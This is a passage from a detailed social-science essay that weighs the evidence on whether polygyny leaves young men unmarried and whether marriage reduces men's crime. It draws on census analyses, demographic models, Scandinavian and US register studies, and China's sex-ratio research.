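Link 2 of the argument is that polygyny leaves some men unmarried, and that limiting each man to one wife would let them marry. This has to be true in the imaginary society of 20 men and 20 women, because 12 men have all the wives. In a real population, the numbers of men and women looking to marry may differ, so whether the claim is true depends on ages, deaths and births.

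It also matters whether men stay single for life or just marry later, say, at 30 instead of 23. Even if every man eventually married, a society could have many unmarried men in their twenties, when men are most likely to be violent.

### The evidence from 2012

Henrich and colleagues relied mainly on a comparison of countries. Satoshi Kanazawa and Mary Still had scored every culture in the *Encyclopedia of World Cultures* on a scale from 0, for cultures where monogamy was both the norm and common, to 3, for those where polygyny was. They had then given each of 157 countries the average score of its cultures, weighted by population. Henrich and colleagues used regression to estimate how the percentage of men over 15 who were unmarried varied with this score. In all six versions of the regression, which had different controls, such as national income, democracy and whether the country was in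 Africa, countries with more polygyny had a higher percentage of unmarried men.

They report that going from a score of 0 to 3 increases the pool of unmarried men by 13 to 27 per cent in relative terms. In the version without controls, about 37 per cent of men are unmarried at a score of 0 and 46 per cent at 3, so the pool grows by about a quarter. Across the six versions, the increase is 5 to 11 percentage points.

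The two versions that control for economic inequality give the lowest estimates. They also cover the fewest countries, 86 compared with 128 in the simplest version. One of these estimates is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the other is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Henrich and colleagues treated the results as preliminary.

Age is a more serious problem. The regressions count every unmarried man over 15 and do not control for how young each population is. Suppose that nobody practises polygyny, every man marries at 25 and everyone who reaches 15 lives to 65. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, 29 per cent of men over 15 are unmarried. If it grows by 3 per cent, a larger share of men are young and the figure is 33 per cent. That difference is nearly as large as the lowest estimate of the effect of polygyny. Highly polygynous countries did have high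 birth rates. In figures that Henrich and colleagues cite, women there had 6.8 children on average, compared with 4.6 in monogamous countries at similar latitudes.

Henrich and colleagues also infer a shortage of wives from Heath and Hadley's study of 90 nineteenth-century Mormon households. The 45 wealthy husbands had 120 wives and the 45 poor husbands had 63. Since these 90 men had 183 wives, Henrich and colleagues conclude that "roughly 93 missing men had no wives".

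That conclusion requires a random sample of a community with equal numbers of men and women, and the 90 households were not a random sample. The wealthy men, who made up half the sample, came from the richest 2 per cent of the community, and the poor men came from the poorest 16 per cent. The study also included only married men. If the richest 2 per cent of men averaged 2.7 wives, as these figures imply, their additional wives would equal only about 3 per cent of the number of men in the community.

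More surprisingly, the poor husbands averaged 1.4 wives. If poor husbands often had a second wife, either many other men had none or the community had more brides than grooms. We can't tell which from a sample of married men.

### Where the additional wives come from

Husbands are older than their wives, on average, in every country with data. In a growing population, more people are born each year than the year before, so this age gap leaves more potential wives than husbands. A man who marries a woman six years younger, for example, chooses from a larger birth cohort than his own.

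If births grow at a rate r per year and husbands are g years older than their wives, there are e^(rg) brides per man. With 3 per cent growth and a six-year gap, this is e^0.18, or about 120 brides for every 100 men, so 20 men could each have two wives while the other 80 had one.

| Growth in births per year | Husband older by | Brides per 100 men | Men who could have two wives if all the others had one |
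| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Any gap | 100 | None |
| 1% | 3 years | 103 | 3% |
| 2% | 5 years | 111 | 11% |
| 3% | 6 years | 120 | 20% |
| 3% | 10 years | 135 | 35% |

These figures leave out deaths and the slight excess of boys at birth, about 105 for every 100 girls. Renate Hartwig makes a similar calculation for sub-Saharan Africa in GIGA Focus Africa (2022). Births there were growing by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so if men married women five years younger, the group of women would be 10 to 15 per cent larger than the group of men.

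The same arithmetic changes the result for the society of 20 men. Its top five men have 13 wives between them. The other 15 could have one each if there were 28 women, or 1.4 per man. A population growing by 3 per cent a year would reach that ratio if husbands were about 11 years older than their wives. That is a large gap, but Hartwig reports that in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, at least four in ten wives are more than ten years younger than their husbands.

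Men tend to die younger than women, which usually adds to the number of women available to marry. Henrich and colleagues note that among foragers, hunting accidents and fighting often leave fewer older men than women, and that under polygyny the extra women can marry men who already have wives. In their supplementary material, they accept that rapid population growth and a large age gap between spouses can prevent a surplus of unmarried men, but argue that no population can keep growing that fast.

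In *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, Hampton Gaddy, Rebecca Sear and Laura Fortunato combined these factors in a demographic model. They used standard tables of death rates to calculate how many women of a given age there are for each man of a given age. They then calculated what share of men could have an average of 2.5 wives if every other man of the same age had one. Each polygynous man needs on average 1.5 more wives than the others, so with R women per man, that share is (R − 1) ÷ 1.5.

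| Life expectancy, men and women | Growth per year | Age gap | Men's age | Women per man | Men who could have 2.5 wives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 and 50 | None | None | 25 | 1.01 | 0.7% |
| 66 and 66 | 2% | 10 years | 45 | 1.18 | 12.1% |
| 30 and 38 | 2% | 10 years | 45 | 1.78 | 52.3% |

The last example is an extreme case, since no country today has such low life expectancy. The second is closer to present conditions, and even there one man in eight could have several wives without leaving any man of his age single. The model assumes that nobody migrates and that couples match at random apart from age and sex. Gaddy and colleagues argue that its estimates are probably too low, because real marriage markets are divided by class and education.

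Two of the three examples concern men of 45, who have had a long time to find a wife. An age gap increases the supply of brides partly by making men wait to marry. If women marry at 19 and men at 29, almost every man may marry eventually, but most men in their twenties are single at any given time. The model therefore supports a strong conclusion about men who never marry, but a much weaker one about young men.

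### What the censuses show

Gaddy and colleagues measured how many young men were actually single, using 84.1 million records from 74 censuses taken in 30 countries between 1969 and 2016. Most of the censuses were from sub-Saharan Africa, with others from North Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Papua New Guinea. They divided the countries into localities, nearly 12,000 across all the censuses. For each locality, they compared the share of married men over 20 who had more than one wife with the share of men in their twenties who had never married.

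If polygyny leaves young men single, localities with more of it should have more unmarried men. They had significantly more in only six of the 74 censuses (8 per cent). They had significantly fewer in 34 censuses (46 per cent), and there was no significant relationship in the other 34.

The six exceptions came from Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mozambique and South Africa. Mozambique was the only one of these countries where the pattern appeared in every available census. In Malawi, for example, it appeared in the 1987 census but not in those of 1998 and 2008.

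This result could depend on how the researchers measured polygyny or which ages they counted, so they repeated the analysis with 116,424 combinations of measures, age ranges and statistical tests. In all but 28 combinations, more censuses had a significant negative relationship than a significant positive one. The share of censuses with a positive one never exceeded 18 per cent.

They ran a similar test on the Mormons, using 1880 US census records of 26 million adults. The census does not reliably identify polygynous households, so they used historical records to pick out 24 counties with Mormon polygyny, 21 of them in Utah, and compared these with 2,451 others. The share of men in their twenties who were unmarried was lower in the Mormon counties than in the rest of the West, the Midwest or the Northeast, but higher than in the South.

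The comparison with the rest of the West is weak evidence by itself, because the frontier attracted many single men. But Gaddy and colleagues also compared each Mormon county with counties elsewhere that had the same ratio of men to women in their twenties. In 19 of the 24 Mormon counties, fewer young men were unmarried than the average for counties with that ratio. This is hard to reconcile with a large group of men left without wives, like the one Henrich and colleagues inferred from 90 households, although it does not rule out a smaller one.

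### Why polygynous places can have fewer bachelors

The extra brides in growing populations explain how men in polygynous places could marry as often as men elsewhere, but not why they often marry more. In the 34 censuses with a negative relationship, controlling for the local ratio of men to women typically weakened that relationship by no more than 18 per cent.

Gaddy and colleagues suggest that places with a lot of polygyny also have stronger norms in favour of marriage. Polygyny leaves fewer women available to single men, but families press everyone so hard to marry that the marriage rate is still higher than in places with less polygyny. The researchers compare this with China, where sex-selective abortion has produced a shortage of women. China still has far fewer unmarried men than Japan or Taiwan, because its norms in favour of marriage are stronger.

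There is some evidence for this explanation in Africa. A detailed study of Kenya in the 1980s and a later comparison of 29 countries both found that people in more polygynous communities want larger families. *Childlessness and Development in Sub-Saharan Africa* found that fewer men and fewer women are childless where polygyny is more common. The result for men could simply be because those with several wives have more chances to become fathers. The researchers had not expected the result for women, and they suggest that people in these regions may value children more. Marriage and parenthood were also religious matters for the Mormons.

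Polygyny is also more common in the countryside, where people tend to marry earlier, so the comparison between localities may partly be a comparison between villages and towns. Gaddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested their explanation.

If the explanation is right, the census results weaken Henrich and colleagues' argument less than they might seem to. Polygyny would still keep some men from marrying, but something else in the same places would more than offset this effect. For example, 40 per cent of men in their twenties might be unmarried in a polygynous district, compared with 50 per cent in a monogamous one. If the polygynous district kept its strong norms but gave up polygyny, its figure might fall to 35 per cent. The census comparison would show fewer bachelors in the polygynous district, even though polygyny was increasing their number there.

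The results are stronger evidence against the claim that polygynous societies have many men with no prospect of marrying. In LSE's *New study challenges claim polygyny drives men to civil war* (2025), Gaddy says polygyny "does not necessarily, or usually, create large numbers of unmarried men". Theories that blame such men for crime or war can be right only if such men exist, whatever the marriage rate would have been under a different marriage rule.

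### Does polygyny make men wait?

The economist Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, reanalysed the census data and objected to how Gaddy and colleagues measured polygyny. They used the share of husbands with more than one wife, which treats a man with two wives the same as a man with five. The census archive also identifies polygynous marriages by finding several wives of the same man in one household. In much of Africa, co-wives live in separate dwellings, and the archive misses their marriages where the census counts each dwelling as a household.

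Deng instead divided the number of married women in each locality by the number of married men. If a district has 130 wives and 100 husbands, the ratio is 1.3 wherever in the district the wives live. However, labour migration can raise the ratio without any polygyny. If 30 monogamous husbands are working in a distant city on census day, their wives are counted in the district but the husbands are not.

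Using this ratio, Deng found that in most censuses, places with more polygyny had more unmarried men in their twenties. The relationship became stronger after controlling for education, population density and the ratio of men to women. Deng also combined the censuses because many covered fewer than 50 localities, too few to detect a modest effect. In the combined data, polygyny strongly predicted that men aged 15 to 29 had never married, especially at ages 20 to 24. The relationship weakened steadily with age after that and was close to zero among men in their forties.

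We would expect this pattern if polygyny delays men's marriages but seldom prevents them. Deng accepts that polygyny need not produce permanent bachelors, but argues that years of waiting can have social consequences even for men who eventually marry. The letter does not give the delay in years, so we can't tell from it whether a typical man waits an extra few months or an extra five years.

*Reply to Deng* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2026) argued that at least two of the three controls were likely to distort the results. Polygyny can change a district's ratio of men to women by affecting who moves in and out. Holding that ratio constant removes part of the effect Deng wanted to measure.

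Controlling for education can also distort the comparison between districts. Polygynous families may be able to afford less schooling per child, while unmarried men may stay in school longer. If so, a very polygynous district can have the same average schooling as other districts only if something else raises its average, such as a large number of unmarried students. Polygyny and bachelorhood would then be correlated among districts with the same average schooling, even if neither affected the other. Deng included education as a rough indicator of marriage norms that might hide the effect of polygyny. Without a better measure of those norms, the results can be misleading whether or not education is included.

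The two sides also describe the results without controls differently. Deng reports that most of the estimates are positive, while Gaddy and colleagues maintain that the new ratio reproduces their earlier finding. They consider the unadjusted comparison the relevant one because they want to know whether polygyny reliably predicts where unmarried men live, whereas Deng wants to know how polygyny affects men's chances of marrying when other things are equal.

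The argument for imposed monogamy is about what happens when a society changes its marriage rule, so it depends more on Deng's question. Judging by the evidence on that question, polygyny probably delays marriage for some young men, by an unknown amount. The two sides largely agree that polygyny doesn't necessarily leave men permanently unmarried.

Researchers also disagree about whether a delay in marriage matters. Gaddy and colleagues point out that men in highly polygynous communities who wait until they are 25 to 30 still marry earlier than men in the West, and they doubt that such men would join an armed group in the meantime. But waiting that long may be harder where people don't yet consider an unmarried man an adult, and where he can't live with a partner before marriage.

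### When population growth slows

Each generation of men can choose wives from a larger group of younger women only while births keep rising, and birth rates in Africa are falling. Men there are also marrying women closer to their own age, though the change has been modest, according to N-IUSSP's *Modest changes in spousal age differences over time in sub-Saharan Africa*, which draws on surveys of more than 920,000 married women in 34 countries between 1980 and 2020.

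Both changes reduce the supply of brides. With a six-year gap, a fall in growth from 3 to 2 per cent lowers the number of brides per 100 men from 120 to 113. If the gap also narrowed to four years, the number would fall to 108.

*The marriage squeeze* (De Swardt and Hartwig, 2025) estimates the combined effect using household surveys from 1991 to 2023. A marriage squeeze is a shortage of available partners for one sex. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the number of men and women who might marry, but this ignores married men who are looking for another wife. When De Swardt and Hartwig took polygyny into account, they found more competition among men than the usual measures show. The imbalance has stayed high since 2006, particularly in rural areas and among Muslims, and they attribute it to slower population growth and narrower age gaps between spouses.

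Their finding does not contradict the demographic model of Gaddy and colleagues, in which both factors matter, but it suggests that the favourable conditions in the model's examples are disappearing. It also does not refute the census comparison, because it concerns how many men compete for each bride rather than how many fail to marry. Men can respond to a shortage of brides by waiting longer, marrying much younger women or looking elsewhere.

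Polygyny is also declining, so married men have fewer wives on average. If the share of wives in polygynous marriages fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and each polygynous husband had two wives, the average number of wives per husband would fall from 1.18 to 1.11. This reduction of about 6 per cent would roughly offset the effect of a fall in population growth from 3 to 2 per cent, but not that of a narrower age gap as well.

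The decline in polygyny also appears to have accelerated the fall in birth rates, according to N-IUSSP's *The role of polygyny in sub-Saharan Africa’s fertility decline*. Less polygyny leaves more women for single men in the short run, but it may leave fewer about 20 years later, when the smaller generations reach marriage age.

### Communities that expel young men

Polygyny can be much harder on young men in small religious communities than national averages suggest. The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, based on the border between Utah and Arizona, is one of the Mormon groups that kept plural marriage after the main church gave it up. In the 2000s, former members described how it had expelled hundreds of teenage boys and young men or pressed them to leave. Newspapers called them the "lost boys". The stated reasons included watching films and talking to girls, but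 critics argued that the leaders wanted fewer rivals for wives.

These communities have large families and large age gaps between spouses, so population growth should ease the shortage of brides there as well. But one man's marriages matter far more in a small community than in a country of 20 million people, where they would make no noticeable difference. If 50 girls in a community reach marriageable age each year, a leader who takes 25 wives has married the equivalent of half a year's brides.

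A young man in a closed sect also cannot look for a wife in the next town without leaving the sect, and few women join from outside. In this church, the leaders decided who married whom and who could remain a member. A village elder in Burkina Faso may compete with young men for a bride, but he usually cannot stop them from looking for a wife elsewhere in the country.

Expulsion also hides the shortage, because once the boys have gone, nearly every adult man who remains may be married. The same could happen on a smaller scale when single men leave polygynous villages for the city. National figures would still include them, but in a comparison between localities they would appear as bachelors in a place with little polygyny. Gaddy and colleagues controlled for the local ratio of men to women, so such movement is unlikely to explain most of their result.

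### Who waits, and for how long

In Burkina Faso, almost 95 per cent of women but only 65 per cent of men are married by the age of 29, according to GIGA Focus Africa. The gap is similarly wide in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. Many of the remaining men marry over the next few years. Young men in Burkina Faso told interviewers that if they were still single at 30 to 35, their families would look for a bride for them. Hartwig suggests that the men's frustration may come less from a fear of never marrying than from not knowing when or whom they will marry.

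Polygyny is only one reason young men wait to marry. Pike's *Men's Economic Status and Marriage Timing in Rural and Semi-Urban Malawi* reports that researchers across sub-Saharan Africa have found young men who cannot marry because they lack wealth and steady work. Polygyny and poverty are hard to separate as causes, because a shortage of brides can raise the bridewealth families demand, and a young man with little money has to save for longer.

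Married men seeking another wife have usually had more time to save. Tapsoba finds in *Polygyny and the Economic Determinants of Family Formation in Sub-Saharan Africa* that these older men respond more strongly than young bachelors to changes in an area's income. The men most exposed to competition are therefore young and poor, and how long they wait to marry may depend on older men's incomes.

Men's chances of marrying also depend on the number of women. *Sex ratios and gender norms* explains that where women outnumber men, polygyny can exist while most men still have at least one wife. Where the numbers are equal or men are the majority, polygyny makes reproduction more unequal. Men are most likely to remain unmarried in the long term where population growth is slow, spouses are close in age and many men still take several wives. Few populations meet all three conditions, because the places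 with the most polygyny have tended to have fast population growth and large age gaps between spouses.

A ban would help young men most under those conditions, if people obeyed it. Hartwig counts 16 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that prohibit polygyny, but people still practise it in 11 of them.

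## Does marriage itself make men commit less crime?

If men commit more crime while they are single, polygyny could increase crime just by making them wait longer to marry. Unmarried men are more likely than married men to commit murder, robbery and rape, and Henrich and colleagues report that this holds among men of similar age, ethnicity and social class. They acknowledge that this does not prove that marriage causes the difference. Men who are less inclined to crime may also be more attractive as husbands, or keener to marry.

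### Which men marry

Danish registers show how large this selection problem can be. *Effect of Marriage and Spousal Criminality on Recidivism* (Andersen, Andersen and Skov, 2015) studied 102,839 men who had a criminal conviction and had never married. Between 2001 and 2004, 9,575 of them married. In the year before their weddings, these men averaged 0.08 convictions, compared with 0.21 for the men who stayed single. They also earned 40 per cent more and were more likely to have children already.

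In the year after the wedding, the share who reoffended was 8 percentage points lower among married men than among single men. Andersen and colleagues then matched each married man with a single man who had a similar criminal record, income, education and family history, and the gap shrank to 2 points. Roughly three quarters of the original gap was therefore due to the kind of men who married.

Matching can only account for differences that the registers record. They don't record a man's decision to change his life, which may lead him both to give up crime and to marry. Andersen and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor would have to more than double the odds of marrying to overturn their result, but such a decision could plausibly have that large an effect.

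The matching may also hide some of the benefit of having a partner. The researchers matched men partly on how long they had lived with a woman and how often they had offended in the previous three years. If a girlfriend had already persuaded a man to stop offending, he was paired with a single man whose recent record was about as clean. The 2 points are therefore closer to the effect of the wedding than of the whole relationship.

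### Comparing a man with himself

Another approach is to compare the same man's married and unmarried years, which removes the influence of anything about him that stays constant, such as his childhood. Sampson, Laub and Wimer (2006), in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?*, did this with men who were born between 1924 and 1932, grew up in central Boston and were sent to reform school as boys. On average, a man was about 35 per cent less likely to commit a crime when he was married. The estimate was similar for the full sample of 475 men, followed to age 32, and for a subsample of 52 men followed to age 70. Henrich and colleagues write as though all the men had been followed to 70.

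According to Henrich and colleagues, marriage halved men's probability of committing violent and property crimes, and their crime rates rose again when they were divorced or widowed. Henrich and colleagues do not give separate figures for widowers, which would be especially informative because a man's return to crime can easily cause a divorce but seldom causes his wife's death.

Such comparisons are difficult because men tend to become less violent as they age. According to Harvard Magazine's *Twigs Bent, Trees Go Straight*, 84 per cent of the Massachusetts men the researchers contacted had committed violent crimes between the ages of 17 and 24, but only 14 per cent did so in their forties. Comparing a man's single youth with his married middle age would therefore show a large drop in violence even if marriage had no effect. Sampson and colleagues adjusted for such differences, so their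 estimate depends on how well the adjustment worked.

Henrich and colleagues also cite a study of Nebraska prison inmates by Horney and colleagues. It examined how the men's offending changed when they moved in with a wife or girlfriend, found a job, entered school, or used drugs or alcohol. Living with a wife roughly halved a man's probability of committing a crime, after controlling for the other changes. The effect was strongest for assault and weakest for property crime. It was about as large as the effect of entering school and much larger than that of being on parole or probation. Living with a girlfriend had no effect.

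That last result might mean that the commitment of marriage matters more than living with a woman. It might also mean that these men married when their lives were going well but moved in with girlfriends at any time. The sample could also make marriage look less effective than it is, because everyone in it went to prison, which leaves out men who married and then stayed out of trouble for good.

### Offending falls before the wedding

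Comparing a man with himself before and after marriage does not fully solve the selection problem, because he can change over time for other reasons. Suppose a group of men commit 100, 80, 60 and 40 offences in the four years before they marry, and 40 a year after that. Their yearly average falls from 70 to 40, a drop of 43 per cent, even though the whole decline happened before the wedding.

Lyngstad and Skardhamar (2013), in *Understanding the Marriage Effect*, criticise most earlier research, including the Massachusetts and Nebraska studies, for comparing averages in this way. They instead looked at offending year by year among all 120,821 men aged 20 to 50 who married for the first time in Norway between 1995 and 2001. The table gives the chances of offending implied by their model for a man who married at 30 in 1998, counting only offences that the police solved.

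| Year relative to the wedding | Any offence | Serious crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years before | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 years before | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 year before | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Year of the wedding | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 year after | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 years after | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 years after | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Average offending was about 22 per cent lower in the five years after the wedding than in the five years before, but all of the decline came before the wedding. For serious crimes, the two averages were almost the same. Part of the early decline is probably due to ageing, because the model accounts for a man's age at marriage but not for his getting older each year. Offending then rose after the wedding, which ageing cannot explain. Lyngstad and Skardhamar suggest that men with a tendency to offend marry during unusually stable periods, and that some later return to crime.

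American records show a similar pattern. Massenkoff and Rose (2022), in *Family Formation and Crime*, linked arrests in Washington State to marriage and birth certificates, and compared people who married with people of the same age who married later. Three years before the wedding, both groups had similar arrest rates. About a year later, arrests began to fall steadily among those about to marry. Their arrest rate had halved by the wedding and then levelled off. The study includes only couples who had a child together at some point, because the researchers needed birth certificates to link marriages to arrests.

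These results make it unlikely that the ceremony or the legal contract does much to reduce crime, but they leave open whether meeting a partner does. Massenkoff and Rose quote an interview by Sampson and Laub about a man whose future wife told him, "Your friends or me." If he gave up his friends to keep her, the relationship changed him before the wedding. If he had refused, she might not have married him, and he would have counted as a single man with bad friends. A relationship can change a man while his willingness to change also affects whether he marries, and researchers can't separate these two effects using arrest records.

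Offending may also have fallen at a different point relative to marriage in the 1950s. An earlier study of the Massachusetts men by Laub and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the two years before marriage, but a decline afterwards. Lyngstad and Skardhamar point out that most of these men married at a time when almost everyone married, and did so young, whereas Norwegian couples in the 1990s often lived together and had children before marrying.

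### Brothers, cousins and live-in partners

If men from troubled families are both more criminal and less likely to marry, the benefit of marriage should shrink when researchers compare close relatives. Kendler, Lönn and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The role of marriage in criminal recidivism* with 239,328 Swedish men convicted of a crime before the age of 20. At any given time, those who had married reoffended at 0.55 times the rate of those who had not. The ratio was about the same among pairs of brothers who both had convictions (0.53) and among cousins (0.55).

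Kendler and colleagues conclude that the link between marriage and lower crime is probably largely causal. Their comparison of brothers is good evidence against shared upbringing as the explanation, and it also weakens genetic explanations, since brothers share about half of the genes on which people differ. It is weaker evidence against a change in one brother's life that led him both to marry and to commit less crime. For example, he may have found steady work or stopped drinking at 27, while his brother did not. Kendler and colleagues also count a man as married only from his wedding, so a decline in crime that began earlier could make marriage look more effective than it was.

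The effect of marriage was also smaller for men who had already committed violent crimes and larger for men whose families put them at high risk of offending. The first finding weakens the argument that marriage reduces violence.

*Associations between cohabitation, marriage, and suspected crime* (Airaksinen, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2023) followed 638,118 people of both sexes in Finland for 17 years from 2000, when they were no older than 14. People who lived with a partner, married or not, were 40 to 65 per cent less likely than single people to be suspected of a crime, depending on the type of crime. When the researchers compared periods in the same person's life, the reduction was 25 to 50 per cent, so stable differences between people explained some of the gap, but not most of it. Marriage brought no further reduction beyond living together, the opposite of what Horney and colleagues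 found in Nebraska. This might be because unmarried couples who live together in Finland today are often as committed as married ones.

*Partnership Transitions and Antisocial Behavior in Young Adulthood* found that, in a survey of 15,875 young Americans, the same person tended to offend less when married. Torbjørn Skardhamar and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in *Does marriage reduce crime?* (2015) and found that most reported less crime among married people, especially men. The association is therefore hardly in dispute. But none of the studies had produced a causal estimate free of selection bias, and only a few had checked whether the marriage or the change in behaviour came first.

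Neither the Swedish nor the Finnish study removes that objection, because no one assigns partners at random. But selection probably doesn't explain everything, since the estimates change little when researchers compare brothers. A committed relationship probably reduces some men's offending, though by less than the simple comparisons suggest. When couples live together first, marrying reduces it little further.

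### How a partner might change a man

One explanation is that a married man spends less time with his friends. Young men commit many of their crimes in groups or under pressure from friends, so a man who spends his evenings at home has fewer opportunities. Andersen and colleagues cite several studies in which changes in a man's friendships accounted for the effect of marriage, and one in which marriage also had a separate effect. But marriage can also bring a man into contact with criminals. In *How Delinquent Brothers-in-Law Undo the Crime-Fighting Benefits of Marriage*, Andersen found that Danish men were more likely to offend after marrying if their new brother-in-law was a criminal.

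A wife may also reduce her husband's offending by supervising him, but the evidence conflicts. If her disapproval keeps him out of trouble, a wife with a criminal record should be less effective. In Denmark, men who married women with recent convictions were 11 percentage points more likely to reoffend than similar men who married women without them, though only 309 men were in the first group. But in Norway, Skardhamar, Monsbakken and Lyngstad (2014) found in *Crime and the Transition to Marriage* that offending fell more after marriage among men whose wives had a criminal record than among men whose wives did not. They speculate that such couples may have decided together to stop offending. The Norwegian study did not match the men as the Danish one did, so its two groups may have differed in other ways.

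The explanation closest to Henrich and colleagues' theory is that a husband has something to lose. This fits the finding that the Massachusetts men offended less in good marriages than in average ones, but staying out of trouble could also make a marriage better. Fatherhood provides better evidence because the timing is more precise. In Washington State, first-time fathers' arrests for property, drug and drink-driving offences fell sharply once their partner was pregnant. Most of the drop came six to seven months before the birth, when many men would have just learned of the pregnancy. Three years after the birth, arrests were still about 20 per cent below their earlier level. Massenkoff and Rose also compared these men with fathers of stillborn children, whose arrests did not fall as much.

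The lasting decline came almost entirely from unmarried fathers. National figures suggest that only 18 per cent of unmarried parents still live together five years after a birth, so supervision at home cannot easily explain the decline. A second child also takes up time and money, but produced only a brief decline. Massenkoff and Rose infer that becoming a father changes what a man wants.

Domestic violence arrests of new fathers, however, rose from fewer than 10 per 10,000 men a month just before the pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth, enough to offset half of the decline in other arrests. In the raw figures, there is a similar spike around marriage. Having a family may therefore make a man less likely to commit crimes outside the home while giving him more opportunity to be violent inside it. A study of only robbery or drug offences would miss that violence.

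Henrich and colleagues also mention an explanation they call speculative, that marriage lowers men's testosterone in monogamous societies but not in polygynous ones.

### From individual men to a whole society

Almost all of this evidence comes from monogamous countries, and much of it from men who already had criminal records. It does not directly show what would happen if a polygynous society limited each man to one wife.

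The finding that marriage adds little to the effect of living together may not apply in societies that disapprove of having a partner or children outside marriage. An unmarried Norwegian man can have both, but a man in such a society has to wait until he marries. The comparison between single people and people with partners is therefore the better guide for those societies. This makes the Finnish result more relevant to Henrich and colleagues' argument than it first appears, even though Finland has no polygyny.

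Marriage may also affect men differently where a husband can look for another wife. The Massachusetts men could not legally take a second wife while married to the first. A polygynist's first marriage might calm him just as much, or he might keep competing for status and wealth so he can marry again. Studies of monogamous husbands cannot show which is true.

A new monogamy rule would mainly affect men who would otherwise have stayed single for longer, and they may respond differently from men who marry anyway. Andersen and colleagues estimate that 1,585 reoffenders in their unmarried group would not have reoffended had they married, assuming marriage worked as well for them as for the men who did marry. The estimate also does not account for whom more than 93,000 convicted men would have married. If women turn down men who commit crimes, the men left single may be those whom marriage would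 help least.

The effect of delaying marriage depends on which estimate we use. Suppose a man offends at a constant rate from 18 to 33, except that marriage lowers the rate by 35 per cent. If he marries at 28 instead of 23, he will commit about 15 per cent more offences over those 15 years. If a fifth of men wait the extra five years and the rest are unaffected, total offending by men of these ages rises by about 3 per cent. The increase would be larger if the men who waited were already more prone to crime, or if they waited during their most violent years. There would be no increase if the relationship lowers offending, marriage adds nothing further, and the relationship begins at the same age in both cases.

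We cannot answer this question by comparing men who marry at different ages. In the Norwegian data, in the years around their weddings, men who married at 23 had about 2.2 times the odds of offending of men who married at 28. But the first group was five years younger at the time, and men who marry young in Norway may differ from other men in many ways, so the gap does not mean that early marriage causes crime.

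Changing the marriage rule for everybody could also affect men before they marry. If a young man expects to find a wife soon, he may begin to behave better to attract one, and the early declines in Norway and Washington could partly reflect this. Once his friends marry, he has fewer companions to fight or steal with. But if wives become easier to find, he may have less need to impress anyone. A study that follows individual men while the rule stays the same cannot measure these effects.

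## Do places with more men than women have more crime?

Researchers can compare places with different adult sex ratios (the number of adult men per adult woman) to learn what happens to a whole society when more of its men are unmarried. Studies of individual men don't answer that question. Henrich and colleagues use comparisons between places as evidence that competition for wives raises crime.

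### A surplus of men is not polygyny

The effect of polygyny on crime is hard to isolate because polygynous places also tend to be poorer and more rural than monogamous ones. A surplus of men can leave just as many men single, and the sex ratio sometimes changes for reasons that have less to do with crime. Among 106 men and 100 women, about 6 per cent of the men have no wife if every woman marries and no man has more than one wife. The share is the same if there are equal numbers of men and women, every woman marries, and husbands average 1.06 wives.

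But where everybody has at most one spouse, a surplus of men doesn't give the most successful men extra wives. Researchers can use such a surplus to test whether men take more risks when they might never marry, but not whether high-ranking men take more risks to gain additional wives. A surplus of men also adds potential offenders to the population, which polygyny does not.

In *Too many men*, Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder (2014) cite cross-cultural research by Ember in which polygyny was most often the norm where women outnumbered men. If polygyny made men more violent, a comparison of societies could therefore find more violence where men were scarce.

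### Missing girls and crime in China

China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Many parents wanted a son, and ultrasound allowed them to abort girls. By 2000, almost 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

In *Sex Ratios and Crime*, Edlund, Li and colleagues (2007) estimated that a rise of 0.01 in the sex ratio increased violent and property crime by about 3 per cent. Provinces introduced China's one-child policy at different times. According to Henrich and colleagues, the researchers used this timing to predict each province's sex ratio, and crime was higher where the predicted ratio was higher. The timing did not depend on a province's economy, but it did depend on personal characteristics of its party secretary. Because the party rotated its leaders, the kind of secretary a province had in one year was unrelated to the kind it had ten years later. The same style of leadership is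 therefore unlikely to have caused both the shortage of girls and the later crime.

The version Edlund, Li and colleagues published in 2013 covers 30 provinces from 1988 to 2004. In that time the sex ratio at ages 16 to 25 rose from 1.02 to 1.06, and arrests per person for violent and property crime rose by 82 per cent. In their preferred estimate, a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio increased arrests by 3.4 per cent, which would explain about a sixth of the rise in crime. Having more men could account for at most 0.5 of those 3.4 points, so the rest would have to come from men behaving differently. Men married at almost 25 on average, so most men in this age group would have been single anyway. Edlund and colleagues therefore suspect that competition for future wives mattered more than the loss of marriage's calming effect.

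Their model treats marriage as a lottery in which a man can win only one wife. He improves his chances by buying more tickets than other men, and a ticket could be anything that makes him a more attractive husband, from job training to stolen money. If a share *u* of the men will stay single, each man in a large population spends −*u* ln(*u*) times the value he places on a wife.

| Men per 100 women | Men left single | Spending per man, as a share of a wife's value |
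| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | None | None |
| 102 | 2% | 8% |
| 106 | 6% | 16% |
| 120 | 17% | 30% |
| 158 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 67% | 27% |
| 530 | 81% | 17% |

Competition among men rises fastest when the surplus of men is small. China's change from 102 to 106 men per 100 women would double what each man puts into competing. Above about 158 men per 100 women, the chance of winning is so poor that men start to give up.

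The evidence for the model is less secure than the headline figure suggests. The estimate changes sign twice as Edlund and colleagues add controls:

| Control added at each step | Change in arrests when the sex ratio is 1% higher |
| --- | --- |
| Sex ratios of other age groups only | +2.8% |
| Lasting differences between provinces | +2.6% |
| Changes that affected the whole country in a given year | −1.0% |
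| Population, income, employment, inequality and urbanisation | −1.2% |
| Welfare, trade, immigration, construction and police spending | −1.7% |
| A separate trend for each province | +3.4% |

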